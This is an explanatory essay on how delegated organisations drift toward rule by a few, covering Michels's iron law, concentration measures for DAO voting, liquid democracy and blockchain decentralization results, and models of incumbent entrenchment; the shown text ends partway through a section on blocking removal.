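# How delegated governance drifts toward rule by a few, and how to prevent it

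## What is oligarchic drift, and how is it measured?

Oligarchic drift is the slow shift of control over an organisation from its members to a few people whom the members can no longer remove without unreasonable effort or expense. Sociologists have studied it since the early twentieth century, first in political parties and trade unions, and later in online communities and groups that record their votes on a blockchain. It is a risk for any group too large to decide everything together, because such a group must delegate some decisions. A *constituent* is a member who hands over a vote or a decision, and a *delegate* is the person or body that receives it. An *operator* is anyone, elected or not, who runs the system day to day and also benefits from it.

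The German Social Democratic Party of the 1900s is a clear example of oligarchic drift. Its statute, adopted at the Mainz congress of 1900, required each annual congress to elect all seven members of the executive by secret ballot and absolute majority. But the ballots given to delegates already had the names of the sitting executive printed on them. Delegates could cross out a name and write in another, but most thought this improper. At the Dresden congress of 1903, a rumour spread that revolutionary socialists from Berlin planned to cross out Ignaz Auer, an executive member who leaned toward gradual reform. The rumour caused enough indignation to stop the plan, which the Berliners later denied having had. Michels (1914) reports the episode in *Les Partis Politiques*, the French edition of his study of party life, and adds that some party leaders held the same posts for forty years, although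 the members had full formal power to replace them.

### Michels's argument

Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist who worked in Italy, published *Political Parties* in 1911, originally in German. He looked mainly at socialist parties and unions, which had tried harder than most organisations to govern themselves democratically, and concluded that they too had come under the rule of a few. He called this the iron law of oligarchy.

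Michels's argument starts from the size of a workers' party, which wants as many members as it can get because workers are weak individually and strong in numbers. In *Oligarchy*, an English selection from the same book, he points out that a thousand people can hardly meet regularly to deliberate and that ten thousand cannot do it at all. No hall is big enough, no speaker can make himself heard, and party business can't wait for everyone to arrive. Some of this is out of date, since online voting removes the need for a hall or travel. But it does not give ten thousand people the hours they would need to study every question, and the rest of the argument depends only on that shortage of time.

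A group that appoints delegates controls them closely at first. In the early Italian farm workers' movement, the chief of a league needed four-fifths of the votes to win election and could not open wage talks without written authorization signed by every member. Members could inspect the accounts whenever they liked, partly so that each would learn enough bookkeeping to take over. Many early English unions chose their delegates in rotation or by lot.

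All of these devices assume that any member could do the job. Once the job required public speaking and considerable legal and economic knowledge, that was no longer true, and the organisations began to train specialists. The German party opened a school in Berlin in 1906. Of 141 students Michels counts, 52 had already worked for the movement, 49 got a post in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 went back to manual labour. In his account, the schools created a separate class of officials without anyone intending it.

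Specialists know things that other members do not, and they run the channels through which the others might find out. Committees took over the important questions and debated them in private, then gave the rank and file summary reports. Party leaders pressed dissenting colleagues to give up independent journals and publish in official papers, which the leaders' own majority controlled. Deputies with parliamentary experience knew when to propose a motion and how to word a question so that a hostile meeting would vote their way. In some German localities, leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to the party congress, often without members noticing.

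The members mostly let this happen. Enrolled members made up perhaps a tenth of the party's voters, sometimes only a thirtieth. Fewer came to meetings, fewer still held posts, and half a dozen or so sat on the executive. Michels thinks the majority grumbles now and then but is glad to have someone look after its affairs. Members also keep leaders in office out of gratitude, because voting out a comrade who has suffered for the cause looks cruel. Office-holders come to regard their office as personal property and threaten to resign when challenged. Ferdinand Lassalle, president of the General Association of German Workers, threatened to resign in 1864 after a member named Vahlteich proposed a change in the rules, and the association expelled Vahlteich.

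Finally, the organisation's own survival replaces its original goal. The German movement had organised to achieve socialism, but by the time it had organised three million workers, it had full coffers and thousands of officials who lived on its wages. A bold move against the state could have lost it everything. The party had once declared its solidarity with the Paris Commune, but it now disowned any antimilitarist propaganda that might bring a member into conflict with the criminal code. Michels gives two motives for this caution: attachment to the organisation, like an artist's love for a finished work, and the fear of thousands of honest family men that they would lose their livelihood if the government dissolved the party.

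Some of these steps are structural, meaning they would operate whoever held the positions. These are size, delegation, specialisation, and the control of information and procedure. The members' passivity and gratitude are psychological, as is the leaders' feeling that they own their posts. The displacement of the goal is partly structural and partly psychological, because it involves both the salary attached to a position and the leader's pride in the work. The chapter headings of *Political Parties* divide the causes slightly differently, into technical and administrative, psychological, and intellectual ones, the last meaning the leaders' superior education and competence. Michels argues that the main cause is a large organisation's technical need for leaders, which would remain even without the leaders' wish to consolidate their position or the members' gratitude and passivity. If he is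 right, choosing more modest leaders or rousing the members will help less than one might hope.

Michels's argument is weak proof of a *law*. He argues from episodes, most of them from socialist organisations of his own day, and never compares how many organisations drifted with how many did not. Parts of his psychology rest on the supposed natural obedience of Germans, which explains nothing. Later researchers have described organisations that stayed democratic for long periods. The mechanism he describes is more useful than the law, because each step gives a reason to expect drift, and we can ask whether a particular organisation has blocked that step.

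### Concentration, entrenchment and exploitation

Michels uses "oligarchy" for several conditions that are better kept apart. *Concentration* means that a few people hold most of the decision power at a given moment. *Entrenchment* means that members can no longer remove those in power with reasonable effort, even when most members want to. *Exploitation* means that a delegate uses delegated power for private gain, harming the constituents.

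Concentration, entrenchment and abuse of power can each occur alone. If a housing cooperative lets its chair sign every contract, but members can dismiss the chair at any monthly meeting, power is concentrated but not entrenched. In a council of 300 people who sit for life with one vote each, no member has much power but nobody can remove them, so power is entrenched but not concentrated. A treasurer who has one vote in twelve and faces re-election next month can still steal the group's money, which is abuse without concentration or entrenchment.

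Michels's own evidence also suggests that concentrated power, entrenched leaders and disloyalty to the members don't always occur together. The German executive was about as entrenched as an elected body can be, yet Michels describes its members as loyal and says they still represented the party's average opinion quite well. When a critic took his theory to accuse every leader of working-class origin of corruption, Michels rejected that reading and replied that he had avoided the moral question as far as he could. He also concedes that a democratic party that cannot do without powerful leaders can at least change them, usually because a rival group has won over the members. Power in such a party stays concentrated even though the people who hold it change.

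The conditions reinforce one another. When few people hold the votes, few have to agree to change the rules in their own favour, and a delegate whom nobody can remove has less to fear from being caught stealing. Oligarchic drift is movement toward concentration and entrenchment. Exploitation, the third condition, is the harm people usually fear from drift, and it requires separate evidence.

### DAOs, token voting and delegation

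Michels had to use congress minutes and party gossip to work out who held power. Some newer organisations, such as decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), publish the raw data. A DAO is a group that governs software or a treasury by votes recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Programs on the ledger, called smart contracts, can hold the money and carry out the decisions that pass.

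Most DAOs use token voting, in which each unit of a tradable token carries one vote. Following every proposal takes time, so many DAOs also let holders delegate their votes to another account while keeping their tokens. A delegate who has collected an unusually large number of votes is a *super-voter*. *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance* (2026) describes monitoring in DAOs as voluntary, so nobody has a duty to watch super-voters. Participants may also act under pseudonyms.

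This is the delegation step Michels described, but without in-person meetings. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes formal decentralisation from effective decentralisation. The rules may let every token holder vote while a handful of accounts decide the result.

### Three measures of concentration

In a hypothetical DAO, ten delegates hold 42, 20, 12, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 percent of the votes. The top figure is realistic, since Madhwal and colleagues found that the largest delegate's median share across 52 DAOs was about 42 percent.

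The *Nakamoto coefficient*, named after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, is the smallest number of participants who together exceed a control threshold. It is found by adding up the participants' shares, largest first, until the total exceeds the threshold. Here 42 plus 20 makes 62, so two delegates form a majority and the coefficient is 2. It would be 3 if decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, and 1 if the threshold were a one-third blocking minority.

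The *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, or HHI, is the sum of the squared shares:

0.42² + 0.20² + 0.12² + … + 0.01² = 0.244

The HHI equals the chance that two votes drawn at random (putting the first one back) belong to the same delegate. Squaring the shares gives large ones most of the weight, and the biggest delegate alone accounts for 72 percent of the index here. One divided by the HHI gives the number of delegates with equal shares that would produce the same value, which is about four in this case. Economists often use percentages instead of fractions, which turns 0.244 into roughly 2,440 on a scale with a maximum of 10,000.

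The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality. It is the average gap between the holdings of two members drawn at random, again with replacement, divided by twice the average holding. It is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and close to 1 when one member of a large group holds everything. Among the ten delegates, the average gap is 11.24 percentage points and the average holding is 10, so the Gini is 11.24 divided by 20, or 0.56.

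If we also count the 90 members of the same DAO who have no votes, the average holding drops to 1 point and the average gap to 1.91. The Gini rises to 0.96, even though nobody has gained or lost a vote.

| Measure | The ten delegates | The same ten and 90 members without votes | Ten delegates with 10 percent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0 |
| HHI | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.100 |
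| Nakamoto coefficient (half of votes) | 2 | 2 | 6 |

A Gini is therefore hard to interpret unless we know who was counted. Ten delegates with equal voting power would score 0.90 if the 90 others were included. Data in *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) show the same problem in three DAOs. Voting power has a Gini of 0.99 in each, but the number of delegates needed to pass half the votes is 1, 13 and 16. The Nakamoto coefficient is more useful for measuring who can carry a vote, and the HHI helps by registering changes that don't alter the coefficient.

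These measures count accounts, but one person can run several, which researchers call Sybil identities. If the largest delegate in the example split into two accounts of 21 percent, the HHI would fall to 0.156 and the Nakamoto coefficient would rise to 3, even though the same person would still control the same votes. The measures also cover only votes. Madhwal and colleagues list other sources of authority in a DAO, including emergency powers and the right to put proposals on the agenda, which someone could hold without any votes. They also warn that concentration does not establish coordination or capture. Two delegates with enough votes to form a majority may consistently disagree.

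### Dictators in voting theory

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules, uses "dictator" and "oligarchy" to describe properties of a rule. A dictator is a voter whose preference always becomes the outcome. An oligarchy is a group that gets its way whenever its members agree, and each member can block a decision. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while respecting unanimous preferences and comparing any two options solely by how voters rank those two. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that under every non-dictatorial voting rule with at least three possible outcomes, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting a preference. Neither theorem involves time, and a rule can be dictatorial from the day it is adopted. In the ten-delegate example, nobody is a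 dictator, because the largest delegate holds 42 percent and the other nine hold 58. Drift would be a rise in the largest delegate's share, which would make that person a dictator if it reached 51 percent. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) brings the two subjects closer together by examining which rules would survive a vote, held under the rule itself, on their own replacement. In one setting, where voters expect everyone to support or oppose each motion as if by independent coin flips and indifferent voters may go either way, only a dictatorship survives. That result concerns changes of rule, but the German Social Democrats drifted without changing their statute.

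### Turnover as the measure of entrenchment

The Gini coefficient, HHI and Nakamoto coefficient measure how concentrated voting power is at one moment, not whether the same people keep it. Suppose two DAOs have the same ten voting shares, with the two largest adding up to 62 percent. In one DAO, those two shares go to new people every year, while in the other the same two people have held them for a decade. All three measures are the same for both DAOs.

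*Turnover* is the share of posts, or of voting power, that passes to new holders in a given period. When the number of posts is steady, yearly turnover is one divided by the average length of tenure. Michels cites an average tenure of four years and four months for ministers of the German Empire, which is a turnover of about 23 percent a year. He compares them with party leaders who kept their posts for forty years, which is a turnover of 2.5 percent. The comparison is not quite fair, because it sets an average for ministers against what look like the longest careers in the party. The gap is still large, and one would expect the party to have had the higher turnover, because it elected its leaders every year while the emperor appointed his ministers.

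Turnover may also be low because members are content. One English cotton spinners' union had a rule that officials should stay in post as long as members had no complaint against them. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after a quarrel with the party's rank and file over the general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them. Michels reads such victories as submission to leaders who seem indispensable, but the voters may have preferred the deputies' view of the strike. The re-election figures fit both explanations equally well.

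High turnover can also mislead. In the German localities where leaders took turns nominating one another, a count of congress delegates would have shown many new names, all from the same circle. A more informative measure is how often office-holders who want to stay are voted out, and whether the winners come from outside the ruling group. Even that would have missed Auer's case in 1903, because the attempt to remove him, if there was one, collapsed before anyone voted. A study of entrenchment therefore also has to look for challenges that people dropped, and for what they stood to lose by continuing.

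## Why does power concentrate even when everyone follows the rules?

Michels supported his iron law only with individual episodes. Economists and computer scientists have since built models in which power concentrates, or escapes control, even though most or all participants act sensibly and follow the rules.

### Monitoring as a public good

Suppose a delegate misuses 10,000 of a club's funds, so that each of its 1,000 members loses 10. An inquiry would cost 50 and recover all the money, but a member who paid for it alone would get only 10 back and end up 40 worse off than by doing nothing. So nobody pays, and the club doesn't recover the money. A contribution of 0.05 from each member would cover the bill, but someone would have to organise the collection, and members would get their 10 back whether or not they contributed.

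Economists call a benefit that reaches everyone, including people who didn't pay for it, a public good. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups tend to supply too little of them. Anthony Downs had applied similar reasoning to voters in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). One vote rarely decides an election, so a voter gains almost nothing by studying the candidates and may reasonably stay uninformed, which is known as *rational ignorance*.

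Voting gives a club member even less reason to pay for an inquiry. Suppose the inquiry only reveals which of two candidates is honest, and members must still vote the other one out to recover any money. If 1,000 other people vote as if by coin flip, the chance of an exact tie, which the member's vote would break, is about 2.5 percent. The member pays 50 for the inquiry and would get 10 back if the vote succeeded, so a 2.5 percent chance of deciding it is worth 0.25. With 100,000 other voters, the chance of a tie falls to about 0.25 percent, because it shrinks with the square root of their number. Ties are far rarer still when one candidate has a clear lead. A member who published the findings would sway more votes, but would still get only 10 back.

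*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) describes the same incentives in DAOs and adds another. Many token holders are investors who own small amounts of many tokens, partly so they don't have to study any one project closely.

The example depends on equal stakes. A member with six times the usual stake would lose 60, and so would pay for the whole inquiry alone. Unequal ownership can therefore improve monitoring, but under token voting it also gives that member six times the usual votes.

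A cheap inquiry helps less than one might expect. If it costs 5, every member would rather pay for it than have no inquiry, but would prefer that someone else pay. When members decide independently, in equilibrium each inquires just often enough that the others are equally well off paying or waiting. The chance that nobody inquires is then 25 percent in a group of two and almost 50 percent in a group of 1,000.

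Members who find it too much work to study the questions have good reason to delegate and little reason to check on the delegate afterwards. Votes go to the few who do study, whose effort serves more people as they gain followers. Strnad finds that extra participation can sometimes make decisions much less accurate, so persuading more members to vote directly is not a sure remedy.

### Reputation and oversight

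Members who can't check everything will probably check the delegates they trust least, so a new delegate works hard to earn a reputation. Once members trust the delegate, fewer of them watch, and the delegate has more to gain from misconduct. Eventually some delegate abuses that trust, and members choose a replacement, who also starts without a reputation. *Delegated Control, Agency Conflicts and Governance Cycles in Token-Based Platforms* (2026) presents this cycle as a model of DAO-like platforms. Fabi, Laturnus and Rossello (2026) work out the mathematics in an early draft with unfinished passages, *Delegated Control, Agency Conflicts and Endogenous Governance Cycles in Token-Based Platforms*.

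In the model, a delegate is either honest or malicious, and members cannot tell which. A malicious delegate who wins a vote can drain the treasury. If members think a new delegate has a 20 percent chance of being malicious, and that a malicious one has a 30 percent chance of attacking in any given term, then each term without an attack multiplies the odds of malice by 0.7. After five such terms, the estimated chance that the delegate is malicious has fallen from 20 percent to about 4 percent.

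This inference fails if malicious delegates always wait until the treasury is large before they steal. Members then learn nothing from a quiet early term, because honest and malicious delegates both behave well during it. Good work isn't a reliable sign of honesty either. Fabi and colleagues find that a malicious delegate has more reason than an honest one to work hard early on, since a more successful platform has more money to steal.

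A member in the model investigates only if the cost is below the product of three numbers: the chance of casting the deciding vote, the chance that an uninformed guess would be wrong, and the difference in value between the two candidates. With a 2.5 percent chance of deciding, guesses that are right 80 percent of the time, and a difference of 10, the investigation is worth 0.05. Better public information discourages private checking because it makes uninformed guesses more accurate, which lowers this figure. Growth also lowers it, because each vote is less likely to decide the outcome, and it enlarges the treasury. Fabi and colleagues conclude that DAOs are safest while they are small.

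Their evidence supports only part of this account. Across 31 platforms, they found 15 attempts to drain a treasury by passing a proposal, 10 of them successful. The attackers first persuaded voters to change control privileges or approval thresholds, then tried to take the money. Most successes came on platforms where few members were paying attention, as the model would predict. But the attackers were outsiders with no previous affiliation, not trusted delegates exploiting their reputations.

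In the draft, attacks become more likely as members grow more suspicious of a delegate, because a delegate who expects to lose office soon has less to protect. This result is in tension with the cycle, but trust may give a delegate the opportunity to attack, while suspicion provides the motive. If so, the most dangerous time could be when a trusted delegate starts to lose that trust.

Members who relax their oversight in this cycle are behaving reasonably, and only the theft requires bad faith. Because the cycle ends with a change of delegate, it explains exploitation better than entrenchment. The economists propose slowing the growth of reputations and paying delegates in tokens, which lose value if the platform fails. Under token voting, though, those tokens also give delegates votes, so this remedy for exploitation could increase concentration.

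### Popularity that feeds on itself

A member who doesn't want to study the candidates can pick one who already has many followers. The *Pólya urn*, a probability model, shows how large a following this habit can give a delegate who is no better than the other candidates.

Two equally able delegates, A and B, start with one follower each. Newcomers arrive one at a time, and the probability that a newcomer joins a delegate is that delegate's current share of the followers. The first newcomer is equally likely to join either. If she joins A, A has two of the three followers, so the second newcomer joins A with a probability of two-thirds. After two newcomers, A has one, two or three followers, each with a probability of one-third.

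The pattern continues, so after any number of newcomers every possible split is equally likely. Any particular sequence of n newcomers in which k join A has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever the order of arrival. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so the probability that exactly k join A is the product of the two expressions, 1/(n + 1), which is the same for every k.

In the long run, A's share is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. One of the two delegates ends up with at least 80 percent in 40 percent of runs, and the leader's average share is 75 percent. If 1,000 newcomers had chosen by coin flip instead, a share of 80 percent would practically never occur. The share also settles, because once there are 1,000 followers, one more can shift it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An outsider would probably take a stable 80 to 20 lead as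 a sign of merit, even though it came from the choices of the first few arrivals.

The result depends on the starting point. If each delegate begins with ten followers, one of them reaches an 80 percent share in only about 0.3 percent of runs. The result also depends on newcomers choosing delegates in exact proportion to their popularity. If popularity influences newcomers more strongly, one delegate eventually gets almost all the followers, and if it influences them less strongly, the shares even out. Real followers can also leave, but followers in the urn model never do.

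### Delegating to better-informed people

*Liquid Democracy* (Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, 2018) tests mathematically whether concentration is harmless when the popular delegates really do know more. In liquid democracy, members can either vote or delegate, and a delegate can pass the collected votes on to someone else. In the paper's model, the question has one right answer, and a member's *competence* is the probability that they vote for it. Members delegate only to acquaintances more competent than themselves, an assumption that favours delegation.

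Suppose one expert is right four times out of five and everyone else is right two times out of three. Everyone knows who the expert is and delegates to her, so the group is right 80 percent of the time. If they all voted themselves, a group of nine would be right about 88 percent of the time, and a group of 101 more than 99.9 percent, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet proved a version of this, his jury theorem, in 1785. Each member who delegates raises the accuracy of their own vote from 67 to 80 percent, but the group's decision becomes less accurate when they all do it.

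Kahng and colleagues prove a limit on *local* rules about when to delegate, under which members consider only their own acquaintances. No such rule can both beat direct voting in some large groups and have its losses in other groups shrink to nothing as the groups grow.

The proof by Kahng and colleagues starts from the fact that a rule can't help unless somebody delegates, so there must be some situation in which the rule makes a member delegate with positive probability. For example, the member might have four acquaintances, two of whom are more competent than the member. The proof constructs a large group in which a great many members are in exactly this situation and share the same two better acquaintances. It adds other members whose competence makes direct voting reliably right by a modest margin. Once enough votes have moved to the two delegates, the group is wrong whenever both delegates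 are wrong. If each errs a quarter of the time, that happens in one case out of sixteen, no matter how large the group is.

Members in this construction can't detect any mistake in their choices because they can't see how many others have chosen the same delegate. A central coordinator could see this, and Kahng and colleagues show that limiting how many votes a delegate can receive avoids the problem as long as nobody is almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong. They also cite a real case from the German Pirate Party, which used liquid democracy, where a linguistics professor received so many votes that *Der Spiegel* likened his vote to a decree.

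*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2021), which Procaccia also co-authored, gives a more optimistic answer. An earlier version, *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021), drops the fixed network of acquaintances and lets any member delegate to any other, with a probability that can depend on both people's competence. It proves that delegation does no harm in large groups if it raises average competence by at least a fixed amount and the largest delegate's share of the votes shrinks toward zero.

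They find that several plausible patterns of behaviour meet these conditions. In one, less competent members are more likely to delegate but choose their delegate at random. In another, everyone is equally likely to delegate and somewhat more likely to choose a more competent delegate. In both, the largest number of votes anyone holds grows only with the logarithm of the group's size.

A third pattern resembles the Pólya urn. Members delegate with a fixed probability, always to a randomly chosen member who is more competent than they are. One can build the resulting groups of followers by adding members one at a time, from most to least competent. Each new member either votes directly and founds a new group, or joins an existing group with a probability proportional to its size. Because new groups keep appearing, no group keeps a fixed share forever.

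This may take a very large membership. In an organisation of 10,000 people where half delegate, the most competent member ends up with about 113 votes on average, or 1 percent. If nine in ten delegate, the average is about 4,100 votes, or 41 percent. The theorem holds in both cases, but few members would find it reassuring if one person held 41 percent of the votes.

*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* also reports that the way people delegate in practice meets the conditions for its positive result. This is good evidence that Kahng's worst case is not typical. The evidence applies less well to DAOs, because both models give each member one vote, while token holders start with unequal numbers of votes.

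Even widely spread delegation can fail when delegates make the same mistakes. In *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026) consider members who delegate before a public report, such as a security audit, appears. Suppose ordinary members are right 60 percent of the time regardless of the report, while a large number of specialists are right 90 percent of the time if it is accurate and 40 percent if it is misleading. If the two cases are equally likely, the specialists average 65 percent, so delegating to them looks sensible. But after a misleading report, the majority of a large group of specialists will almost certainly be wrong, when the majority of a large group of ordinary members would almost certainly have been right. Gilbert and colleagues prove that choosing delegates by average competence can do harm in this way. Their most cautious alternative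 is for members to delegate only to people who are more competent than they are, whether the report is accurate or misleading.

### Rewards, scale and free identities

Blockchains pay the people who keep them running, which gives larger participants a further advantage. A *node*, a computer that helps maintain the ledger, typically earns rewards in proportion to the computing power or tokens behind it. In *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains*, Kwon, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked whether any system of rewards could spread this power evenly in a *permissionless* blockchain, which anybody can join without approval.

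A system is (m, ε, δ)-decentralised if at least m participants run nodes and the most powerful participant has at most 1 + ε times the power of the one at the δ-th percentile. A participant's power includes any that others have delegated to them. For example, if m is 1,000, ε is 9 and δ is 15, at least 1,000 participants run nodes, and the most powerful has at most ten times the power of the one at the 15th percentile. A fully decentralised system has a large m, and ε and δ are both zero, so everyone has equal power.

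Four conditions are together sufficient to reach this state with probability 1, whatever the starting distribution:

- At least m nodes earn a profit.
- Participants cannot earn more by pooling their power in so few nodes that fewer than m people run one.
- A participant at or above the δ-th percentile cannot earn more by running several nodes than by running one.
- Over time, the power of the strongest node falls to within 1 + ε times that of the node at the δ-th percentile.

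The third condition usually requires a *Sybil cost*, which Kwon and colleagues define as the extra amount one person pays to run several nodes, compared with several people running one each. Expensive equipment does not create a Sybil cost, because it costs the same whoever buys it.

Suppose rewards grow with the square root of a node's power. A node with power 100 earns 10 shares and a node with power 1 earns one, so the small node grows faster for its size and the relative gap narrows. But the owner of the large node can split it into 100 nodes of power 1 and earn 100 shares. A high enough Sybil cost (the extra cost of running many nodes instead of one) would make splitting unprofitable. Without one, the system could discourage splitting by reducing everyone's reward as the number of nodes rises, but then participants would earn more by pooling.

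The impossibility proof builds on this conflict. When identities are free, only rewards exactly proportional to power remove both the incentive to split and the incentive to pool. Kwon and colleagues show that the best proportional scheme is at least as likely to reach decentralisation as any other. Yet under proportional rewards, the power of rich and poor participants grows at the same average rate, much as followings do in the Pólya urn, so the initial gap closes only if the poor are extraordinarily lucky.

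The theorem puts an upper limit on a probability, so "impossibility" is slightly too strong a word. The limit is very low when the starting gap is wide. If the participant at the chosen percentile starts with a ten-thousandth of the richest participant's power, their chance of ever catching up is below roughly 1 in 100,000, even assuming that fortunes can change quickly. Kwon and colleagues examined a Bitcoin mining pool in which the median miner had less than a ten-thousandth of the largest miner's computing power.

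The theorem assumes that participants seek only profit, and many seem to behave that way. Miners often lend their computing power to a pool operator to avoid the cost of running a full node and to earn a steadier income. In the 10,000 blocks before 15 October 2018, four addresses produced half of Bitcoin's blocks and three produced half of Ethereum's. Other motives can limit this concentration. On some blockchains, token holders elect the block producers and may refuse to elect several nodes that appear to belong to one person. This creates a partial Sybil cost, although a rich participant can get around it with fake profiles.

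Another assumption is that everyone reinvests the same fraction of their profit. If large holders spent more of their income and small holders saved more, the gap could narrow. Fixed costs widen it because a small node may not earn enough to cover them, so real returns often favour size even more than proportional rewards do. Ethereum has since switched from computing power to staked tokens, but Kwon and colleagues had already found that ordinary stake-based rewards leave the same incentive to pool and the same gap between rich and poor.

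The most important assumption is that no trusted party checks identities. A body that knew who owned each node could impose a Sybil cost by charging extra for an owner's second node. But it would also decide who may take part, so it would itself be a powerful operator. Kwon and colleagues left open whether a blockchain could impose a Sybil cost without such a body.

Fabi and colleagues have since added another reason why identity matters. In their model, a delegate who robs the treasury can return under a new name, so members cannot punish theft by excluding the thief. If identities were permanent, members could withhold part of a delegate's pay until the delegate had served honestly for a long time. If delegates were patient enough, this contract would attract honest delegates and deter malicious ones.

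The theorem covers rewards for maintaining a ledger, and most DAOs pay little or nothing for voting, but the argument about splitting also applies to votes. If a DAO gave large holders fewer votes per token than small ones but could not tell who owned which account, a large holder could split their tokens among many accounts and recover the lost votes.

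## How do those in charge make themselves hard to remove?

People who already run an organisation can often change a rule that a large holder might get around by splitting tokens among many accounts. They can do this because the current rules also determine who may amend them. This gives them a say in who will hold power later, so concentrated power can become entrenched without anyone breaking the rules.

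### Reforms that would go too far

An arrangement can last even when everyone involved would prefer another one. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) gives the example of an absolute monarchy ruled by an elite. Both the elite and the middle class would prefer a constitutional monarchy, in which the middle class has a larger say. But the middle class would use that power to bring in democracy, which it likes best and the elite likes least. The elite foresees this and keeps absolutism.

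Suppose the elite gets 5 a year under absolutism, 6 under constitutional monarchy and 2 under democracy, and that constitutional monarchy would give way to democracy after one year. Compared with keeping absolutism, reform gives the elite 1 more in the first year and 3 less in every later year. The elite is better off reforming only if it values each year less than a quarter as much as the year before. The middle class could promise to stop at constitutional monarchy, but once in power it would have strong reason to break that promise.

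The notation x → y means that some group is strong enough to change arrangement x and all its members prefer y. In symbols, x → y if {i : wᵢ(y) > wᵢ(x)} ∈ Wₓ, where wᵢ(x) is what person i gets under x and Wₓ is the collection of groups strong enough to change x. Any two groups in Wₓ must share a member, so that rival groups can't push through opposite changes.

The *acyclicity* condition requires that the arrows never form a loop s₁ → s₂ → … → sₖ → s₁. It also rules out similar loops when the people in power under one arrangement compare several replacements for it. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if this condition holds and people care enough about the future, an arrangement x is stable exactly when there is no *stable* y with x → y.

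One can apply this definition without circularity by starting with an arrangement that nobody with the power to change it wants to leave, then working backwards. Democracy is stable because the middle class controls it and prefers no other arrangement. Constitutional monarchy is unstable because it leads to democracy. Absolutism is stable because the only arrangement the elite prefers to it is constitutional monarchy, which wouldn't last. If the preferred changes formed a loop, there might be no arrangement to start from.

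In the example, absolutism lasts because the best alternative, a constitutional monarchy, is not secure. If a court or a foreign treaty could guarantee that the constitutional monarchy would survive, the elite would adopt it at once. Protecting outgoing rulers can therefore help the people they rule, though it may look like an undeserved concession.

The same logic applies to smaller organisations. A party executive might keep its members uninformed, even though informed members recruit and argue better, because they could also manage without the executive. The model assumes that rulers foresee the later steps. Louis XVI called the Estates General in 1789 to repair his finances and lost control of what followed, although near-bankruptcy had left him few other options.

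### Voting rules and admissions

A rule can also stay in force after most members stop supporting it, because the rule itself sets how many votes it takes to change it. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied this in *Choosing How to Choose* (2004). In their model, members want a low threshold for passing proposals if they expect to favour change often, and a high one if they mostly like things as they are.

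Suppose a committee of nine needs six votes to pass anything, including a new voting rule. If only five members prefer a simple majority, the six-vote rule stays, even though those five are a majority. Barberà and Jackson call a rule that needs s votes *self-stable* if, for every alternative rule, fewer than s members prefer the alternative.

The committee could have got into this position innocently. Suppose it began with simple majority rule, and five members voted to raise the threshold to six. A year later, one of them changes her mind. Five members now want the old rule back, but they need six. If the same threshold applies to dismissing the chair, four loyal members can keep the chair in office as long as they like.

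Barberà and Jackson therefore consider constitutions with two rules, one for ordinary decisions and one for amendments. If the committee needed six votes for ordinary business but only five to amend its rules, the reformers would win. An amendment rule can protect a minority from a temporary majority, but it can also protect incumbents even when the majority against them lasts.

Those in charge can also control future votes by controlling who gets to vote. Kevin Roberts, in *Dynamic Voting in Clubs* (1999), models a club that admits candidates in a fixed order. Current members decide by majority how many to admit, and each newcomer gets a vote. In a club of three, for example, the first two members might prefer five members to three, but three to nine. The third member wants nine, and so do the next two candidates. If the club grew to five, those three would form a majority and admit four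 more people. The first two members foresee this, so they outvote the third and keep the club at three, even though all three current members would prefer a club of five to a club of three.

### Losing office and keeping influence

Formal rules are only one source of power, so an elite that loses control of them may not lose much power. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson distinguish formal power, which comes from laws and offices, from informal power, which comes from money, organisation or force. Their model explains how an elite can respond to democracy by investing more in informal power.

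Suppose the elite gets its way whenever its spending on informal power exceeds the citizens' strength, which varies unpredictably from year to year. The elite stops spending when one more unit would raise its chance of winning by too little to justify the expense. Under the old regime, it stops at 10. Democracy then gives the citizens an advantage worth 4. If the elite now spends 14, its spending minus that advantage is again 10, and one more unit would raise its chance of winning by the same amount as before. It therefore stops at 14 and gets its way as often as it did under the old regime, but spends 4 more.

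The offset is perfect because of the model's assumptions, in particular that each unit of informal power costs the same and that the prize is equally valuable under both regimes. If the citizens' advantage were so large that matching it cost more than the prize was worth, the elite would give up. But the model still explains why the elite can outspend a much larger group of citizens. Each member of a small elite gets a large share of the prize and so has reason to contribute, whereas the citizens are like the club members who wouldn't pay for an inquiry.

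Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical case is the American South. After the Civil War, the planters lost their slaves, and the freedmen gained the vote. Over the following decades, the planters used some of their informal power to rewrite the formal rules, and they regained much of their control through violence, poll taxes and literacy tests.

### How incumbents block each step of a removal

Incumbents can interfere with every step of removing them. Suppose 60 of an association's 100 members want a new board. They have to learn what the board has been doing, get a motion onto the agenda, pay for their campaign, and still be a majority when the vote takes place. If they win, they have to take over whatever the old board was running.

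Control of information stops a challenge earliest, since members who don't know about a problem won't try to fix it. The German socialist leaders had this control through the party press. Control of the agenda and its timing comes next. A board may hold the vote on a motion before the motion's supporters have organised, or in a week when they are away. It can also tie an unpopular item to a popular one so that members must accept both or neither. An incumbent who abolishes a term limit removes a date on which the question of replacing them would have come up automatically.

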